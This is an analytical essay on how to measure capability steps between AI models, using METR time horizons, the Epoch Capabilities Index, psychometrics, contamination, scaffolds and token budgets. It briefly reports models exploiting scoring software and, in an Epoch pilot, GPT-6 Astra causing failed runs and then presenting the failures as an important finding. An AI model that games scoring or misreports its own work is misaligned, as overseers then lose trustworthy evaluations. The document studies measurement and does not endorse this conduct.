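In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about five hours. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about two and a half months later. With a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, the step is log₂(12/5), or about 1.3 doublings.

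The uncertainty is much larger than that. METR estimates it by redrawing its task families, tasks and attempts at random thousands of times, refitting the curve each time, and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For Opus 4.6, the range is 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings, almost three times the step. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein warning, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

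As with two ECI scores, much of the error is common to both models and cancels when a developer compares them, so the error in a step is smaller than the two ranges suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, found that a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR still says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best one, and a 20% lead is about a quarter of a doubling.

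Errors that affect only the newer model do not cancel, and they are common near the top of the scale. Lee quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 at the time was 320 minutes, so the step between the two models could have been anywhere from 0.6 to 1.9 doublings, depending on a single task.

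In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That limit is only 0.4 doublings above Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours. METR could show that a model had passed the limit, but could not reliably measure by how much.

### Tasks matter more than the curve

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method. Its fitting procedure had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task, so METR had overestimated their horizons. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or 0.3 doublings, and had less effect on earlier ones. It lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. Comparing that corrected figure with the uncorrected 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 gives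 a step of 1.2 doublings, while using uncorrected figures for both gives 1.4.

METR then tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved the model's results. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so even a few make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially in this test, so the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would shrink from 1.3 to about 0.8 doublings.

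METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. About 15% of its tasks are public. When METR used only the private ones, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while other models' horizons generally changed by 5% to 10%. By that measure, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is only about half a doubling. Nearly all of the drop came from a few research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

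Errors in the human times also affect the horizons. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. Some tasks probably rank among the longest because their times are overestimated, which lengthens the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this could cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but METR stresses that the size of the effect is very uncertain. ErnestScribbler found an error that makes horizons too short. METR ignores people who try a task and fail, though their failure suggests that the task is longer than the successful times imply. Including them raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

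METR's list of limitations, published in January 2026 by one of the main authors of the 2025 paper, covers several other problems that affect the use of doublings as a measure of step size:

- Horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. They are similar for software and mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen.
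- A 50% horizon of a given length does not mean that people can hand over all shorter tasks. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.
- METR cannot measure a 99% horizon. It would need about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves.
- A doubling of the horizon does not double the share of work that a model can automate, because the remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.
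- Nobody has defined what a horizon of months or years would mean. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most months-long human work involves other people.

The slope of the curve also affects how much improvement a doubling represents. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) points out that when the curve is almost flat, the horizon can double very quickly with hardly any improvement. At a slope of 0.6, a model that doubles its horizon raises its success rate from 50% to about 60% on tasks as long as its old horizon. At a slope of 0.1, the same doubling raises the rate to only 52%. A developer that reports a step in doublings should therefore also report how much the success rate rose at a few fixed task lengths.

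### How the doubling time has changed

Kwa and colleagues published the first estimate in March 2025. They found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. They were more confident in the trend than in any single horizon, because errors in the task set shift most models' horizons in the same direction. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

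In early 2026, METR released a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. It had 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 that take people at least eight hours instead of 14. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. The new set moved the horizons of existing models by very different amounts, in minutes:

| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
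|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 4.0 doublings on the original tasks and 5.9 on the new ones. For the step from o3 to GPT-5, the figures are 0.6 and 0.8. A developer has to test both models on the same version of the tasks, as with a revised benchmark index.

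The trend became steeper because the weaker models moved down and the stronger ones moved up. The table lists METR's doubling times for the two sets, with the November 2026 update in the last row.

| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4x |
| Original | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Original | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6x |
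| Original | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10x |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17x |
| November 2026 | Recent models | About 3.6 months | 10x |

The choice of period affects the conversion from doublings to months as much as the choice of tasks does. On Time Horizon 1.1, a step of 1.3 doublings is about five and a half months of progress at the rate since 2023, but less than four months at the rate since 2024. METR's long-run doubling time did not change with the new tasks because METR reused the earliest models' old horizons instead of retesting them.

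### The November 2026 update

By spring 2026, the task set was close to its limit, and longer tasks are expensive to build. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would give up weeks of work to do such a task.

METR published its new results on November 20. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) focus on abilities that could help AI speed up AI research. They use both time horizons and another index, MCI, which has its own modeling method. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added some tasks that are more open-ended and others that it estimates would take people far longer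 than those in the original set.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon has continued to grow exponentially and now doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is slower than the 89 days METR found for models since 2024 on Time Horizon 1.1, but faster than the 131 days for models since 2023. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled about 1.7 times in the seven months between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Astra, close to the 1.9 doublings expected at the new rate. However, the two models' horizons were measured on different sets of tasks, and changing the tasks has previously shifted individual models' horizons by more than half a doubling.

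Models did worse when the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI models, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily with reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer. They find the method harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed testing models on more creative work and was not surprised by the weak results.

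For a safety plan, this matters most if the danger is AI that improves itself. A new model could be two doublings ahead on tasks with checkable answers but no better at deciding which experiments are worth running. Its time horizon would then overstate how much better it had become at doing research alone. The time horizon might still accurately reflect the danger of a cyberattack, because an attacker can easily check whether a break-in has worked.

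### Forecasting a step and converting it to ECI points

Before training, a developer can forecast the new model's time horizon from the trend or from its planned compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that quadrupling effective compute adds about 0.9 time-horizon doublings, so a fourfold limit on effective compute is roughly a limit of one doubling. If that relationship still holds, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would correspond to about 1.4 fourfold increases in effective compute.

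Forecasts from the trend have been too low. The measured horizon doubled 1.3 times in the two and a half months between those models, compared with 0.6 times at the rate since 2023 and 0.9 at the rate since 2024. Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. Opus 4.6 was already at 12 hours by February, and by November the best models reached about a working week on METR's new tasks.

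A full measurement of the finished model requires about a thousand runs and usually takes METR one to two weeks, partly because its staff check for cases where the model exploited the scoring software instead of doing the task. A developer that took a step every month would spend a quarter to a half of its time on this test, unless it ran the test alongside other work.

A developer that already tracks the ECI can convert its points into doublings very roughly. At the 131-day doubling time that METR published in early 2026, horizons double 2.8 times a year while the best ECI score rises by about 14 points, or about five points per doubling. At the 3.6-month doubling time from November 2026, the figure is closer to four. Single pairs of models vary more. The step from o3 to GPT-5 is 0.8 doublings on Time Horizon 1.1 and either 2.9 or 5.7 ECI points, depending on the version of the index, so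 one doubling corresponds to between 3.5 and 7 points. The conversion also assumes that a doubling is the same gain in ability at every task length, which Nguyen and Fithian dispute for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

Even a good conversion from ECI scores would give only the horizon on METR's kind of task. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used ECI scores to estimate METR horizons for recent models and compared them with the horizons OpenAI and Google had reported for work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the kind of task, because benchmarks favor clear-cut problems that software can mark, and real work is messier. The gap may also partly depend on whose working time was used to measure the tasks. Kwa and colleagues found a 5- to 18-fold difference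 in task times between contractors and maintainers, which would account for much of the gap if the companies measured tasks by the time their own experienced staff need.

A constant gap would not affect the size of a step, because it cancels when a developer divides one horizon by another. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. If the gap is widening, a step of one doubling on METR's tasks corresponds to less than one doubling in the work people give to AI models.

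## Whether equal steps on a scale mean equal gains in capability

A doubling of the time horizon or a fixed increase in ECI points may not always mean the same gain in useful ability. If that gain changes as models improve, a rule such as "no more than one doubling" or "no more than five ECI points" would allow larger gains in ability at some times than at others.

### The case for measuring by tests

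Proponents of output-based measures argue that a model's danger depends on what it can do. A model that can break into a power company's network is dangerous whether its developer used 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP to build it. They also argue that test results track capability better than compute does, and that test scales have meaningful units, so a rise of five points is a definite amount of improvement. They conclude that developers should measure the size of a step by test results.

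Few people would dispute that a model's danger depends on its capability, although it also depends on safeguards and on who uses the model. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and did much better on tests, which supports the claim that outcome measures track capability better than compute does, though they could still track it poorly. The claim that equal steps on an outcome scale mean equal gains in capability is harder to defend, because a scale can rank models correctly without showing how far apart they are.

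### Equal on the index, unequal at work

Epoch AI has tested whether benchmark scores predict performance at its own jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes giving AI models tasks that the staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The staff marked the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. In the October 2026 round of 11 tasks and six models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65%.

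A month later, Hong (2026) reported on their successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level at the top of the ECI. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's score rose 17 points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, while OpenAI's did not change from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. The ECI would show steps of similar size, because the two companies' models were close together on it both times. With so few tasks, some of the 17 points may be luck.

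The hand-graded scale also has uneven units. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Only the top of this scale has a definite meaning. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from the study because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try, and its staff now partly automate that work.

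The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of real freelance projects that an AI model completes to an acceptable standard. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. The gain from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 can be described as 7.5 percentage points, which sounds small, or as almost a doubling, which sounds large. Both correctly describe the change in the share of projects completed, but neither shows how much more capable Fable 5 is.

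A general index can also hide differences between skills. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A planner who worries about AI that builds its own successors might care more about the software score.

Some of the tests are unsound. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks that month. It verified one, judged three to be flawed and found too little information to judge the other four.

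### Order without distance

A critic of AI capability scales argued in 2026 that none of them gives reliable distances between models. A score's usefulness depends on how closely it tracks the ability that the test measures, and how closely that ability tracks what people care about. If both relationships are positive, even loosely, the model with the higher score is more likely to be the more capable one. The difference between two scores reliably shows how much more capable one model is only if both relationships are almost exact. Vocabulary, for example, has a natural unit, the word, and people who know more words tend to be better at a language. But learning a thousand words greatly improves a beginner's ability and hardly affects that of someone who already knows 30,000.

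IRT does not remove the difficulty, because its units depend on the curve that converts capability into a score. The ECI uses the logistic curve by convention. Suppose models A, B and C score 27%, 50% and 88% on the same benchmark. The step from B to C is 2.0 times as large as the step from A to B with the logistic curve, and 1.9 times as large with a curve based on the normal distribution, which fits most data about as well. Lopsided S-shaped curves change this ratio more. It is 1.4 with a curve that levels off sharply near 100%, and 2.7 with that curve's mirror image, which levels off slowly there.

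Scores on many benchmarks can rule out some of these curves, but only if every benchmark has the same curve apart from its difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models. Suppose three models have capabilities 1, 2 and 3. Someone could relabel them 1, 2 and 6, and bend every benchmark's curve so that a model at 6 gets the score that a model at 3 used to get. The predicted scores would stay the same, but the upper step would be four times as large as the lower one. Actual benchmarks match the logistic shape to varying degrees.

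The critic concedes that the choice of curve barely affects the long-run trend. A model's ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with its rank among all models, so any reasonable curve shows steady improvement over several years. But a different curve could change the size of the gap between two particular models, which a developer needs to know to measure a scaling step.

### Rasch, Mokken and IQ

One well-known way psychologists avoid an arbitrary unit is the Rasch model, which requires all questions to have the same slope. One unit of ability then multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor, about 2.7, on every question. The ECI's benchmarks do not meet this requirement. Based on the slopes Epoch AI gives, a ten-point rise in ECI multiplies the odds of success by about two on WeirdML and about eight on ARC-AGI. A developer could build an index from benchmarks with matching slopes,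 but would have to discard many others. Even then, the index would have an interval scale only for the odds of answering test questions, and those odds need not rise in proportion to the ability to do mathematics or attack a computer.

Mokken scaling assumes only that more capable models do better on every question. It allows curves of any rising shape, but it can only rank models, not measure the distances between them. The ECI falls between Mokken scaling and the Rasch model. It lets slopes differ between questions, so a step on the scale no longer multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question, as it does in the Rasch model. It still gives distances between models, but only because it assumes a fixed shape for the curve.

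IQ tests have had the same problem for much longer. In the classic method, test makers rank people by score, match the ranks to positions on a bell curve, and set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are therefore equal by definition, but the first takes a person past about 34% of the population and the second past about 2%. IQ predicts school results and job performance fairly well, but this doesn't show that the two steps are equal gains in intelligence.

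The Australian psychologist Joel Michell makes this objection to psychometrics, the science of mental testing, as a whole, arguing that psychometricians assume mental abilities are quantities when they should first test whether they are. This matters in practice when researchers join school tests for different ages into one scale. Depending on the method, the spread between pupils can grow or shrink with age, and there is little evidence about which result is right. The ECI joins tests across an even wider range with much less data. It has about 40 benchmarks and a few hundred models, while a test of human ability may draw on hundreds of questions and thousands of people.

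### Two pictures of the same progress

The choice of scale matters most when two popular scales disagree. The best ECI scores have risen in roughly a straight line since late 2024, while time horizons in minutes have curved steeply upward. The table compares four models released in 2025, using ECI scores from Epoch AI and horizons from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 before its March correction.

| From | To | Gain in ECI points | Gain in minutes | Gain in doublings |
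|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | 5.1 | 61 | 1.0 |
| o3 | GPT-5 | 3.2 | 93 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.1 | 106 | 0.6 |

Progress slows down if measured in ECI points and speeds up if measured in minutes. ECI scores are uncertain by about three points in either direction, so the apparent slowdown could be partly noise. The speedup in minutes follows from regular doubling, because each doubling adds more minutes than the last.

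Treating each minute of time horizon as an equal unit of capability gives strange results. With METR's correction, the time horizon is 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, a gain of 426 minutes. By that measure, an update that took about two and a half months would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. In doublings, the same step is 1.3, about a tenth of the 13 doublings between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. At the 80% success rate, the gain in minutes is less extreme, at about 40% of Opus 4.5's time horizon.

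Doublings give a more believable picture. The critic suggests this is because the time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for that person, so a difference in ability multiplies the time. Kwa and colleagues' contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same software problems, but few people would call the maintainers 18 times as intelligent. On this view, an exponential rise in task length reflects a fairly steady rise in ability.

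The opposite view is also reasonable if capability means economic usefulness. Employers pay for work by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be worth twice as much. But METR itself warns that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work a model can automate. Neither view shows that each doubling is the same gain in ability.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

The choice of units affects estimates of how much AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though it advises caution about its estimates from before 2023. METR's time horizon shows a smaller acceleration, of about 40%, in October 2024. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

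The critic offers another explanation, that the tests changed at about the same time as the models. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, most of them in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills reasoning models are best at. Adding these benchmarks shifts the index's measure of general ability toward those skills. The newer benchmarks also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones on average, or about twice as steep without the penalty that Epoch AI's fit places on extreme values. In the statistical model, a quick rise in scores can result from more capable models or steeper benchmarks, and how much is attributed to each depends on the assumption that all benchmarks share one curve.

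METR's chart might contain a similar distortion. Its tasks come from separate collections, one of short single actions and another of longer projects. Progress appears to speed up after models have solved about a quarter of the tasks, which is roughly where the short collection ends. If the long tasks separate models more sharply than the short ones do, steady progress would look faster from that point on. The two charts would then agree because they share a flaw, so METR's would not be independent evidence for Epoch AI's.

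Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the speed-up on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a set of programming problems. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, and checked how well each predicted the following six months. It repeated this with four ways of choosing which models to include.

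For three of the measures, two straight lines gave the best forecast, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI points out that WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the settings in which developers now train them. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily miss a change.

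This is good evidence that the speed-up is not just an effect of which models Epoch AI plotted or the curve it drew through them. It is much weaker evidence against the critic, because the forecasts compare trends on scales whose spacing the fit has already set, and the mixture of tests could produce the same pattern of scores. The WeirdML result, which comes from one set of problems throughout, fits the critic's explanation better than the other results do, but it also fits Epoch AI's.

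The trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) breaks in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, so reasoning alone cannot easily explain the break. A better test would run many older and newer models on one fixed set of tasks, with a range of difficulty wide enough to challenge both. Epoch AI says the lack of such benchmarks is the main limit on its analysis. It also says that its three measures showing acceleration focus on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, and that progress in other skills may not have sped up as much.

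This uncertainty would also affect a step limit set in ECI points. Six months of progress amounted to about 4 ECI points on the old trend and 7.5 on the new one. If the speed-up is real, a five-point limit now correctly blocks steps that used to take more than seven months. If the tests caused all of the apparent speed-up, the limit has unintentionally become almost twice as strict.

### Removing six suspect benchmarks

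*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), an economic study, shows how much the spacing on a capability scale can change while the order stays the same. To measure how fast AI was getting cheaper at constant quality, Zhu built a capability scale similar to the ECI from 4,605 scores, covering 782 models and 64 benchmarks, ten of which link older models to newer ones. Zhu then estimated how prices depended on capability in each 13-month period, and how much they fell for models of equal capability.

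Zhu also checked the ten linking benchmarks for contamination, which happens when a model has seen a test's questions or answers during training. Zhu tested whether each benchmark behaved differently for models from different years that had similar estimated capability. Six of the nine benchmarks that could be tested this way did. Contamination would explain the pattern, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

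Removing the six benchmarks and refitting the scale hardly affected the order of the models. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998. The estimated fall in prices changed a great deal, depending on how Zhu handled the uncertainty in the capability scores:

| Treatment of the uncertainty | Yearly price fall, all ten benchmarks | Yearly price fall, six removed |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the scores as exact | 59% | 32% |
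| Shrink uncertain scores toward the typical score | 53% | 30% |
| Average over many plausible scores | 40% | 29% |

On a logarithmic scale, the yearly decline slowed by 0.51 in the top row and 0.40 in the middle row. In the bottom row, which uses the method Zhu chose in advance, it slowed by only 0.17, and the range of uncertainty includes no change. Zhu does not know which treatment is correct. The list of suspect benchmarks comes from Zhu's own check, so the price results do not confirm that those benchmarks were contaminated.

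Removing the six benchmarks barely changed the overall gain in the average capability of models on sale, which was 1.48 standard deviations over the period with all ten benchmarks and 1.55 without the six. But price rose only about half as strongly with capability, because the gaps between models had changed. A scaling step is also a gap between two models. Zhu did not measure how much individual steps changed, but they could have changed even with a correlation of 0.998.

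High correlations with other measures don't show that equal steps mean equal gains in capability either. Zhu's scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ECI across 504 models, and Zhu remarks that almost any competent measure would do as well. A stricter comparison, using answers to individual questions on five benchmarks, gave a median correlation of 0.73, and only 0.10 on chess puzzles.

Small error bars can also mislead. Zhu expected the scale to be least precise for the strongest models but found it was most precise for them, because laboratories and leaderboards test those models on more benchmarks. The error bars are calculated on the assumption that the shape of the scale is right, so they do not cover errors in its spacing.

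### Exact ratios of the wrong quantity

Ratios of effective compute have a clear meaning, but they measure computation, and the argument about danger was about capability. Psychologists face the same problem with reaction time, which has an exact unit but is only weakly related to intelligence, so someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as intelligent.

Only a capability scale could show whether fourfold steps in compute bring equal gains in capability. In Ho and colleagues' formula, every fourfold step adds about 5.5 ECI points, but that is because the formula is a straight line fitted to scores as the ECI spaces them. Whitfill and colleagues put the gain from each step at 0.9 doublings of the time horizon, which is a constant gain in capability only if every doubling represents the same gain.

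Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024, or slightly more than one fourfold step. If that rate has continued, the yearly step in raw compute has stayed the same while the yearly gain in ECI has nearly doubled. Better methods may explain the difference, in which case effective compute grew faster. A point on the ECI may also represent a smaller gain in capability than before. Compute figures cannot distinguish these explanations.

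If equal steps on a test's scale don't mean equal gains in capability, a developer's estimate of effective compute from those scores will be distorted too, and the conversion magnifies the error. Under the formula of Ho and colleagues, an error of 0.1 units in the size of a step, about 2.4 ECI points, changes the estimated ratio of effective compute by a factor of 1.8.

### Comparing scales with one another

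Defenders of capability scales can reply that no measure begins with a perfect unit. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed slightly between their fixed points, and scientists developed a sound temperature scale by comparing instruments and improving the theory behind them. AI researchers might make similar progress by converting between scales.

Epoch AI intends ECI points to be evenly spaced, but notes that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to them. When the index launched, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If this rate held for both weak and strong models and across different kinds of tests, it would suggest that equal steps on each scale represent something real.

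The agreement between these two scales is weaker evidence than it seems that either has evenly spaced units. METR's method and the ECI both use the logistic curve. Because most models attempt nearly all of METR's tasks, a model's horizon closely follows the share of tasks it completes, which rises by about six percentage points with each doubling of the horizon. The logarithm of the horizon is therefore close to an ordinary test score, and two test scores can easily agree without either having evenly spaced units. The conversion between horizon doublings and ECI points may also fail for single steps. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by 0.6 doublings, which converts to about three ECI points, but the ECI did not rise. The uncertainty in the ECI scores could hide a gain of that size.

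Thermometer makers also had fixed points outside their instruments, such as the freezing and boiling points of water. The nearest equivalent for AI is a human standard, such as work good enough that Epoch AI would accept it from an employee. One such standard can fix only one point on a scale, so a developer would need several, at different levels of ability, to check whether the distances between them are even.

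### Testing for particular dangers

Another reply is to measure the dangerous ability itself instead of general capability. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used security tests built on recent software vulnerabilities, to reduce the chance that the answers were in the model's training data. These tests give a success rate at a specific kind of attack. A rise from 10% to 30% means that three times as many of those attempts succeed, whatever it implies about the model's intelligence.

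Testing each capability separately avoids the problem of the general scale, although a test still differs from a real attack. It also replaces one measure with many, since the same step can be large for hacking and small for biology.

For some decisions, the order of models is enough. A developer that has decided not to release any model able to complete a certain attack needs to know only whether the new model can complete it. Order is also enough to compare models by date. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, performs about as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. Stretching the scale would not change this result, because the comparison only matches models of equal ability.

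A safety margin is harder to define on a scale without meaningful distances. Anthropic's first policy could set a sixfold buffer because it measured effective compute, which can be compared as ratios. A developer that relies on tests alone cannot meaningfully require that a model be six times less capable than a dangerous one. It can instead rank the tests for a particular danger by difficulty and set its warning at an easier one, such as completing the early stages of an attack but not the whole. The developer can use past models to estimate how long the gap between the easier and harder tests has usually lasted, in months or in fourfold increases of compute. It would still be assuming that the next model will cross the gap no faster than earlier ones did.

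## How test conditions and gaming change the measured step

Even on a perfectly uniform scale, the size of a scaling step can be mismeasured in two ways. A model's score can change when the model hasn't, for example because testers gave it better tools. The model can also become more capable without the measure registering it, for example because people found a better way to use it while its training compute stayed the same. Test scores are more prone to the first error and compute counts to the second. Developers can cause either error by accident or on purpose.

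### Prompts and scaffolds

When a test gives a model a computer and a long task, testers can change its score through four main choices:

- The prompt can tell the model to keep going after a failure, or how much of its budget remains.
- The scaffold can make the model plan first, or check its work before submitting it.
- The token budget limits how much text the model can read and write.
- The number of attempts decides whether the model can recover from a wrong answer.

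In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks such as finding facts on the web and reading files. The scaffolds were ReAct, a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats; one that made the model write a full plan before acting; and one that divided planning, acting and checking among three roles. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, while the gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points. The Opus figure leaves out attempts spoiled by a software fault, and counting those as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. ReAct also had somewhat different tools, which may explain part of the difference.

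Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but among Anthropic's models, the most capable one gained the most on the harder tasks. Starace also cites Pimpale and colleagues (2025), who reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation.

METR (2026) found much less difference in February. Critics had suspected that METR understates models' abilities because it uses its own general-purpose scaffolds instead of Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. METR therefore measured Claude Opus 4.5 with both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 with both Codex and Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before carrying one out. When METR repeatedly resampled its data at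 random, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

METR's explanation is that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check on the work as it proceeds, whereas METR's tasks run without human input. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, even though there was no user to respond.

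These results are compatible if a poor scaffold hides much of a model's ability but polishing a decent one adds little. If so, the main danger in measuring a step is uneven effort across models. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon paper and less on the rest. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites METR's finding that on some tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions.

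### Token budgets and repeated attempts

The token budget can matter even more. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, raised the limit on a set of hacking tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million in *More compute, more capability*. The leading models' time horizon at 80% success rose from about 2 hours to about 14, or 2.8 doublings, without further training. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated, because AISI puts the longest task in the set at 12 hours.

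Small token budgets hide a model's ability on long tasks before short ones. AISI found that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. In a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Other kinds of test respond very differently. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit up to 999 answers. They counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. The table gives the average gains.

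| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
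| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The two columns of gains overlap because later submissions also use tokens, and the FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. Even so, the gains show that no single correction would convert scores from one budget to another.

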